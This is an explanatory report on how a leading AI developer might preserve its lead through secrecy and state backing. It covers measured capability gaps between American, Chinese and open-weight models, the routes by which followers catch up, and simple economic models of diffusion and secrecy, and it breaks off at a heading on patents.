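# How a leading AI developer can keep its lead, and what state backing changes

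## What does it mean to lead in AI, and why try to keep the lead?

A few developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each works to get ahead of the others or stay ahead. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) asked whether the leading team has tools that will let it keep its lead, for example "by closing off its research". He also asked what difference it makes if that team is a state or has a state's close support.

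When Dafoe wrote, researchers did most basic AI work in the open and published it to win recognition. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic asset. Dafoe also suggested that leaders would arguably be right to stop their capabilities from spreading if a race is likely and a close race carries more risk of catastrophe than one with a clear front-runner. Dafoe called the second condition plausible and important, but asked whether it is robust.

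The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not, and the research behind them. The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer trying to catch up.

### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by running examples through the network, measuring the errors in its output and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Anyone who copies the finished weights has a copy of the trained model.

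The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect data from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pre-training as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

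Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They reward it for answers that people prefer, or for solutions to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, filters and web access. They may sell the resulting system to the public or run it only inside the company. A withheld model is one that its developer keeps for its own use or shares only with chosen partners.

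The expert report estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and extra computing when models are used, and less from making models bigger. A follower that matches the leader's largest training run may therefore still be behind.

### The assets behind a lead

A lead in AI depends on ideas, model weights, computing power, data and people. How a rival can get hold of these differs a good deal from one to the next.

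Ideas are the methods and know-how for building better models. A developer's unpublished ideas are its algorithmic secrets. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) notes that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If a leader's secret gets out, the leader can still use it and loses only the advantage it gave over rivals.

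Weights are just as easy to copy, but a thief gets one finished model and little of the knowledge needed to make the next. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can copy some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. It needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot by itself move the frontier forward, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But it can spread capabilities quickly, even from models whose developers guard the weights.

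Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Chips can't leak to rivals as information can, but rivals can buy their own unless a government prevents the sale. Governments usually do this through export controls, which are legal rules that allow goods, software or knowledge to go to foreigners only with government permission.

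Some data is available to anyone on the internet, while other data belongs to a single company. Developers also get data from the people who use their systems, so a company with many customers has data that a newcomer lacks. Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, the main difference between them would be their access to compute and data. Full openness about ideas would therefore shift the competition to assets that money can buy and that governments can control somewhat more easily.

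An AI developer needs people to make its other assets work together, but people change jobs. Bostrom lists the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread.

### Measuring a lead

There are two ways to measure how far ahead a leader is. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's best systems today. The time lag is how long the follower needs to match what the leader has now.

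Which developer leads, and by how much, depends on the tests used to measure it. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its competitor Anthropic. On software engineering tests alone, Anthropic's model led by 167 to 164.

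Analysts usually measure a time lag by finding when the leaders were at the follower's current level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, did this for cybersecurity and found that in October the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

If progress is steady, the time lag equals the capability gap divided by the rate of progress. If the frontier and the follower both improve by 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lag of four months. If both speed up to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points. A leader can therefore stay the same number of months ahead while the capability gap widens. Which measure matters depends on what the lead is for. A developer that wants to pause for safety tests should count months, while a customer or an army comparing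 two systems will care about the capability gap.

Neither measure is exact, because public scores leave out models that developers have not released. Dafoe asked how confident a leading team can be about its rivals' performance. A team that sees only its rivals' released products has reason to be cautious.

### Who leads in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead in AI, with Google close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are level on Epoch's index at about 174, as the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted in late November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the time, which brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra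 first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but rated it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including both leading ones, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion, has OpenAI heading for about $70 billion, and calls the frontier a two-horse race. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, uses the same image but is gloomier about OpenAI, describing it as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the last one).

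### Why a developer would want to keep its lead

The most obvious motive for keeping a lead is profit. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter hold that a firm cannot capture the value of its new ideas if everyone can use them immediately, so some degree of monopoly is needed to pay for the research. Bostrom observes that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that even a brief monopoly on it can bring in money. Companies with equally capable models have less room to charge extra. Consistent with this, Anthropic and OpenAI are tied on the index and charge the same list price for their top models.

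Secrecy is not always more profitable, though. A firm can give software away and earn from the services around it. Researchers like to publish, partly to show their skill to other employers, so a company that forbids publishing may find it harder to hire them.

Power is the second motive, and governments share it. Dafoe expected that advanced AI could bring extreme power and wealth to whoever has it, and listed cyber operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering and AI research itself among the fields where it might do so. Part of this motive is fear, because a team may care less about winning than about who wins if it doesn't. In models of AI races, enmity is how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. An American company that dreads a Chinese victory, or a Chinese company that dreads an American one, has high enmity even if it expects to gain little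 for itself.

The same prospect of power gives everyone else a reason to want the lead to shrink. Bostrom cites Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued in 2015 that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

The third motive is to have time for safety work. A developer a year ahead can stop for six months to test and repair its system and still be first. It can also accept safeguards that make the system slower. If a rival is only two weeks behind, the developer may lose its lead by doing either. Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would make races this close.

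These motives conflict once a developer has a lead. A developer that wants profit or power will want to extend the lead, while one that wants safety has to be willing to spend that time on safety work, even if rivals catch up. Most developers presumably want some of each, so a company that says it needs to be ahead for the sake of safety may still use the time to extend its lead.

### What a developer can close and what it can leave open

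Closing off research means withholding methods, results, code or models that the developer could have published. Developers rarely withhold everything or nothing. Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and assesses each dimension separately. He notes that even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have been more open, for instance by running live cameras and microphones in their offices.

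- **Science and source code.** This is the dimension that most affects how close the race is. Bostrom thinks openness costs little while advanced AI is far off, since the information would spread anyway, and more as it approaches. A developer could start open and close later. But a policy that it can reverse is no credible promise to share the eventual benefits.
- **Data.** The case is much like that of code, with users' privacy as an added concern. Many data sets serve one application and would do little for a rival's research.
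- **Safety methods.** Developers should share them, as long as this does not give away too much else.
- **Capabilities and expectations.** Telling the world what a system can do, and what is coming, helps society prepare. In some models it also makes the race more intense.
- **Goals and governance.** Openness here is generally welcome. Competitors who expect to gain something from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

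OpenAI provided a current example of the fourth kind in November 2026, when Pachocki published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Parekh reads the chart as showing that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a withheld model already near 0.73. Pachocki conceded that competitors would get a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Competitors did not get the models' weights, and they can't compare the figures precisely with their own because each company measures perplexity on its own data.

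Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a state to see when and where to intervene and take over a leading AI project. But openness about science and code leaves less for any one state to seize, because it spreads the work across many developers and countries.

### State backing as a scale

State backing is any tie through which a government supports, directs or owns a developer. It ranges from almost nothing to complete control.

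| Step | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Sets rules for every developer in its market | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 |
| Subsidy | Gives money and leaves most decisions to the company | The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays part of the cost of new chip factories |
| Contracts and direction | Buys from the developer and sets tasks or priorities | The US Defense Department's contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each |
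| Part ownership | Holds shares in the company | The US government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, agreed in August 2025 |
| State-run project | Owns the work, pays for it and decides its aims | The Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs |

Regulation counts as zero on the scale of state backing unless it favours one developer over the others. A government can favour a developer this way without paying it anything. Dafoe mentions China's exclusion of Google and Facebook as a way for a country to build up its own AI champions.

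A company can also move along the scale, as Intel did from subsidy to part government ownership. The US government first promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act. In 2025 it bought shares in the company, largely with grant money it had promised but not yet paid out.

Dafoe's third question covers both a leader that a state closely supports (the middle of the table) and a leader that is itself a state (the bottom row). Dafoe thought a leader could move towards the bottom row, because if governments come to regard general AI as a critical military or economic asset, they may try to take control of the research, close it to outsiders and treat it as a matter of national security.

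## How long do leads in AI last?

The value of a tool for keeping a lead, to a company or a government, depends on how soon rivals would catch up without it. In late 2026, the top American developers overtake one another every few months. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, which are largely the same, trail theirs by about four to eight months on most measures.

### Between the top developers

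Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. Eight days later, Hong reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

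OpenAI can hardly have learned anything from Fable 5.2 in eight days. Training takes weeks or months, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic released its model. The two companies may have been level all along, in which case the 5-point lead reflected only which released first. If Anthropic had relied on that lead and paused for three months of safety work, it would have been sharing first place by the second week.

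The company in first place has changed 12 times since March 2023, or once every three to four months on average, according to Globaia, which runs a dashboard on Epoch's data. The top score rose from 122 to 174 over the same period.

Indexes rank the same models differently. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first, while Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead on a test of scientific research tasks.

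Epoch's scores also shift after release. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee wrote about it and 169 in October. Those 3 points equal more than two months of progress, half the lead that Fable 5.2 seemed to have. In November Epoch adopted a new statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a way to compare two models directly. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 3 points lower in October, and a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same score. Epoch can therefore be fairly sure which of two models is better, but much less sure how many months separate them.

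### Chinese and open-weight models

Two public bodies also measure how far followers are behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied the leading Chinese open-weight models, and NDTV reported its estimate of how far behind they are.

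| Follower | Time lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months (similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025) | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | About 4 months (similar to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026) | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
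| Leading Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | UK AISI, in NDTV |

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is from which models solve which tasks. On its scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI then works out the time lag from the release dates of the best American models. Epoch uses a similar method on whole benchmarks. It treats a model's expected score as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty.

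The size of the gap depends heavily on the tasks. CAISI keeps PortBench, one of its software benchmarks, unpublished so that developers can't train on it. Each task is to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, the scores were 75.3% and 81.0%. Both models scored close to 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, so that test can't show a gap. Z.ai rated its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of its own software benchmarks.

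Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, is similarly uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. The Decoder found it far behind in hard mathematics, scoring about 39% on a benchmark where some American models get close to 90%.

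*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how far Kimi K3 could get in a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The two institutes also gave it 41 tasks in exploiting flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the strongest models did in about 20 of the tasks. Its overall cyber score is based only on those 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

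News reports often give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

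A lead of a few per cent in test scores can still amount to many months of progress. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. The 6.6-point difference is only 4%, but at 14 points a year it is almost six months of progress. Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences on it mean little. On tests with a maximum score, the percentage difference also shrinks as both models approach the maximum, even if the difference in ability does not.

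The gap may widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of chip export controls.

A gap in points doesn't always match the gap in months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points over the period in which open-weight models were four months behind, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. That conversion assumes steady progress, while actual scores jump when developers release new models. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag had also grown slightly, from three months in October 2025, while UK AISI saw the lag narrow. Both now give figures that include four months, so they disagree mostly about how large the gap was in 2025.

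### What the measurements miss

Withheld models are the largest omission. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with publicly released models. Epoch includes the AI co-mathematician, a Google system for mathematical research, in its data but gives it no score because Google has not released it in a form that Epoch could test.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives an idea of how much withheld models can affect the measured lead, because CAISI also had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. On the browser-exploitation benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Including Mythos Preview increases the American lead on that test from 19 percentage points to 36.

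A developer may also have a model for some time before the public gets it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Dating the frontier by public releases would miss those four months. Followers hold models back too, so simply adding a few months to every American lead would be wrong.

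CAISI switched off some of the safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do. Its results therefore show the capabilities available to the developer, which is the right measure for a race, though customers get a version that refuses more requests.

### How followers catch up

Followers have at least seven ways to gain on a leader:

- They read its publications, which describe what worked and spare them the experiments that failed.
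- They hire its staff, who bring know-how that nobody has written down.
- They study its products, and may distil its models.
- They buy from the same suppliers. A maker of chips or training data that solves a problem for one developer can sell the solution to the next.
- They steal weights or documents, or a government steals them on their behalf.
- They discover the same thing independently, since every developer starts from the same public research.
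- They learn that something can be done, and so which line of research is worth paying for.

A leader can stop publishing, guard its files and pay its staff to stay, but it cannot prevent rivals from making the same discoveries independently. It could hide the fact that something is possible, but only by not announcing or selling it, and most companies need the sales.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 show how fast these routes can work together. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the details of its training method secret and hid the raw reasoning from users. But it announced that the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that results kept getting better with more such training and more time to reason.

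DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model on 20 November, ten weeks later. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, with the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek already had experience with reinforcement learning, and in early 2024 it had published the algorithm it used for R1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The length of OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek depends on which dates are compared. DeepSeek's R1 came a little over four months after o1-preview, but only five weeks after the full o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. Business Today reports Stanford's finding that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. On Epoch's index, however, the full o1 scored 142.7, and an updated R1 nearly matched it with 142.2 on 28 May 2025, more than five months later. By then OpenAI had o3, which scored about 147, so DeepSeek was still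 behind.

OpenAI can't have gained more than a few months by hiding its method. The exact gain is hard to say, because nobody knows how fast DeepSeek would have been if it had known the method.

Industrial secrets have rarely lasted long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, a survey of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year. The firms said information leaked through staff who moved, informal contact between engineers, professional meetings, suppliers, customers, patents and rivals taking products apart.

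A rival that learns how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that an imitator needed on average about 70% of the time the original developer had taken, and about 65% of the money. In AI, rivals now often go from first hearing of an advance to matching it in less time than Mansfield's firms expected it would take for the information alone to get out. The comparison is rough, because Mansfield relied on managers' estimates and many of the products needed new factories.

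### A simple model of catching up

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed an equation for how technology spreads. They had in mind farmers and firms that adopt new methods faster if they are better educated. It also works as an illustration of an AI race:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

T is the frontier's level of technology and A is the follower's. The left-hand side is the speed at which the follower improves, and φ (phi) is the rate at which the follower absorbs what the leader already knows. With φ = 2 per year, a follower would close half the gap in about four months if the frontier stood still.

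The frontier doesn't stand still. Suppose that T grows at a constant rate g. The follower then settles into a steady state in which it grows at the same rate, so that dA/dt = gA. Putting this into the equation gives gA = φ(T − A), and therefore

T/A = 1 + g/φ

This ratio expresses the capability gap. In a time τ the frontier grows by a factor of e^(gτ), so it was at the follower's present level τ years ago if e^(gτ) = 1 + g/φ. The time lag is therefore

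τ = ln(1 + g/φ)/g

The numbers below are invented. At a rate of g = 1 per year, the frontier grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

| Case | g | φ | Time lag | T/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 4.9 months | 1.5 |
| Follower absorbs half as fast | 1 | 1 | 8.3 months | 2 |
| Follower absorbs a quarter as fast | 1 | 0.5 | 13.2 months | 3 |
| Frontier grows twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 4.2 months | 2 |

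A leader that keeps its research secret, guards its weights or restricts its products is trying to lower φ. Halving φ lengthens the lag from 4.9 to 8.3 months, which is well short of double because the follower absorbs a smaller share each year of a larger gap.

A leader that speeds up its own research raises g instead. Doubling g raises T/A from 1.5 to 2, so the follower is further behind in capability, but the time lag falls slightly, to 4.2 months. In this model the lag can never exceed 1/φ, which is six months when φ is 2, however fast the frontier moves. Faster research gives the leader a better product or weapon than its rivals have, but to get more months for safety work, it has to make itself harder to copy.

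The model leaves out the follower's own discoveries. A follower that only absorbs what the leader knows can approach the frontier but never pass it, so the equation can't produce the 12 changes in first place since 2023. The model suits a developer that mainly imitates others, but it describes Anthropic and OpenAI poorly because both do their own frontier research. It also treats φ as fixed, although a follower short of chips may understand an advance and still be unable to use it.

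## Does keeping research secret slow rivals down?

The simplest way for a leader to become harder to copy is to stop publishing its research. Secrecy does slow rivals down, but in AI it seems to gain the leader months rather than years, and it holds back small rivals much more than large ones. The leading American developers have still become far more secretive since 2020, and even companies that give their models away keep some details of how they made them secret.

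### From publishing to withholding

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later. OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020. It kept the weights of GPT-3 private, but it published the number of weights (175 billion), the mix of training data and many details of how the model was trained.

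OpenAI stopped sharing its research so openly when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* is about 100 pages long, mostly on test results and safety, but it leaves out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it had.

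ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier and turned language models into a business. For a decade, technology companies had recruited academics by offering higher pay and promising they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT, the top AI firms asked employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

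Google DeepMind had more research to protect than most labs, having produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or gave away valuable techniques, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The best Chinese models take about six months to catch up, so by the time an embargoed paper appears, a rival may already have worked out most of what it contains.

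By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped disclosing the training code, number of weights and data set sizes for their top models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the most capable systems as the least transparent. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 came without training code and only 4 were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of the survey.

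These companies still publish a lot, but they are selective. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally would not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but it has released many papers on safety. OpenAI's chart of perplexity shows how much its models have improved, but not how OpenAI improved them. Both companies have also asked for significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models, out of concern for trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

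Meta and the main Chinese developers have shared more of their work. Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onwards, though in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it made open source. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights and describe their methods in papers, but they don't release their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found none that described its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

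### More papers, fewer details

Companies are publishing more AI papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts AI preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. It lists 822 preprints from 2022 whose authors all worked in industry, 1,902 from 2024, and about 36% more than that from 2025. Total output grew about as quickly, from 14,805 in 2022 to 33,061 in 2024, so industry's share stayed a little under 6%. The count is rough because the authors' employers are unknown for about 30% of the papers.

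*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a slightly different pattern in conference papers. The share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, despite a decline after 2020. The paper attributes the decline to companies moving to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing. Its data end before GPT-4, so they don't cover what happened once the leading developers became more secretive.

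Neither count distinguishes a paper on speech recognition for a small language from a recipe for training a frontier model, and a leader has reason to hide only the recipe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much companies disclose about such recipes. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering the data and compute behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, not far above the 2023 average of 37. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

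Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. Fewer companies also took part, with 30% of those approached agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Many indicators, such as whether a company explains its rules for users, have little to do with competition.

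Training data and training compute, both useful to a rival, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Google, OpenAI and four others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Even the Israeli company AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, did not reveal its training compute in 2025, though it had in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26.

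### What a rival has to work out for itself

A follower can use a published idea immediately but has to rediscover a secret one, and most of the cost of rediscovery comes from failed attempts. Suppose ten methods look equally promising and only one works. A follower that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average, while one that has read the leader's paper needs a single attempt. A follower without the paper could save time by trying all ten at once, but it would have to pay for all ten.

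Developers rarely publish their failures, but DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes two approaches that did not work well for the company: rewarding the model for each step of its reasoning, and a form of tree search like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. A rival considering either approach could avoid spending money on it, or at least start from the problems DeepSeek ran into.

A paper does not give everything away, however. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna considers code more dangerous to share than papers or data. Her reason is that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because they depend on careful tuning and on the computers used. DeepSeek, for example, published the paper and weights for R1 but not the training code or data, and within days the company Hugging Face started a public project to recreate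 the missing pieces.

A developer can't sell a model without letting rivals see what it does, how fast it answers and what it costs. Rivals can also estimate the compute used to train it, as Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes, even though the leading developers have stopped reporting how many weights their models have. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A rival then knows roughly how much it would have to spend to follow the leader, but not what the leader did with the compute.

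Rivals also learn that a result is possible. In the example of the ten methods, a follower that doubts whether any of them works may not start. Once a leader demonstrates a working product, the follower can justify paying for all ten attempts. With o1, OpenAI even told its rivals which method to try.

Secrets also get out. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said was the model's design. According to the firm, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights, divided into 16 "experts", only a few of which process each word. OpenAI has never confirmed this.

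GPT-3 and GPT-4 allow a rough comparison of openness with secrecy. OpenAI published a lot about GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers the weights of a comparable model, OPT-175B, almost two years later. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet Meta released Llama 3.1, which it rated as comparable, only 16 months after GPT-4. Secrecy can't explain why Meta caught up faster the second time. By 2023 the success of ChatGPT had persuaded companies to spend far more on catching up, and this evidently mattered more than whether OpenAI published its methods.

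### Why secrecy favours the largest team

Bostrom offers a small model of what happens when nobody shares ideas. He calls it too simple to be realistic, but it makes the effect of team size clear. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. The chance that a lone researcher has found a given idea after y years is

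p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the chance of having found all k ideas is p^k. In a team of n researchers who share everything with one another, the rate is n times as high, so the team's chance of finding a given idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and its chance of finding all of them is q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to build the AI in that time.

With r = 0.1 and y = 5, the lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding a given idea, and a team of ten has a 99% chance.

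| Ideas required (k) | Lone researcher succeeds | Team of ten succeeds | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 6% | 98% | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 97% | about 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 93% | about 10,000 to 1 |

The larger team's advantage grows with every extra idea because the lone researcher has to be lucky each time. The effect is even more extreme over short periods, when a team's chance of finding an idea is roughly proportional to its size. Ten people then have about 10 times the chance of one person if the AI takes one idea, and about 100,000 times the chance if it takes five. Bostrom contrasts this with open research, where everyone shares ideas and whoever adds the last one wins. A team's chance of winning then rises roughly in proportion to its size, so small groups have a better chance than they have under secrecy.

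The same assumptions also give the delay that secrecy causes. A team finds a single idea after 1/(rn) years on average. To find all five it needs

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/(rn) ≈ 2.28/(rn)

years. (The last idea takes the longest, since by then only one is left to find.) If the leader publishes four of the five, a follower has to find just one.

| Follower's team | All five ideas secret | Four of the five published | Delay from secrecy |
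|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 22.8 years | 10 years | 12.8 years |
| 10 researchers | 2.3 years | 1 year | 15 months |
| 100 researchers | 2.7 months | 1.2 months | 6 or 7 weeks |

Secrecy that would delay a lone researcher by more than a decade delays a team of a hundred by less than two months. This is one reason OpenAI's secrecy can matter a great deal to a university laboratory and very little to Google. Closed research therefore favours the largest team, which is not always the leader. A small company that is briefly ahead might do better if everyone published. Bostrom says closed development would probably benefit large corporations and national projects, and a state can also impose secrecy by law.

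Followers can get around a leader's secrecy by sharing research with one another. In the model, ten lone researchers who publish everything they find count as a team of ten. Chinese developers do something like this. Moonshot AI based the design of its 2025 Kimi K2 model closely on DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had used Alibaba's Qwen models to make smaller versions of R1. An American leader that hides its research from these companies competes with their combined staff.

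In reality, some ideas are harder than others, and one often leads to the next. This makes the figures in the tables unreliable, though the effect would probably still run in the same direction. Large teams also waste time on coordination, and a team that has all the ideas may still lack the chips to use them. If a large team had too few chips to test its ideas, the effect could reverse.

### Secrecy or patents

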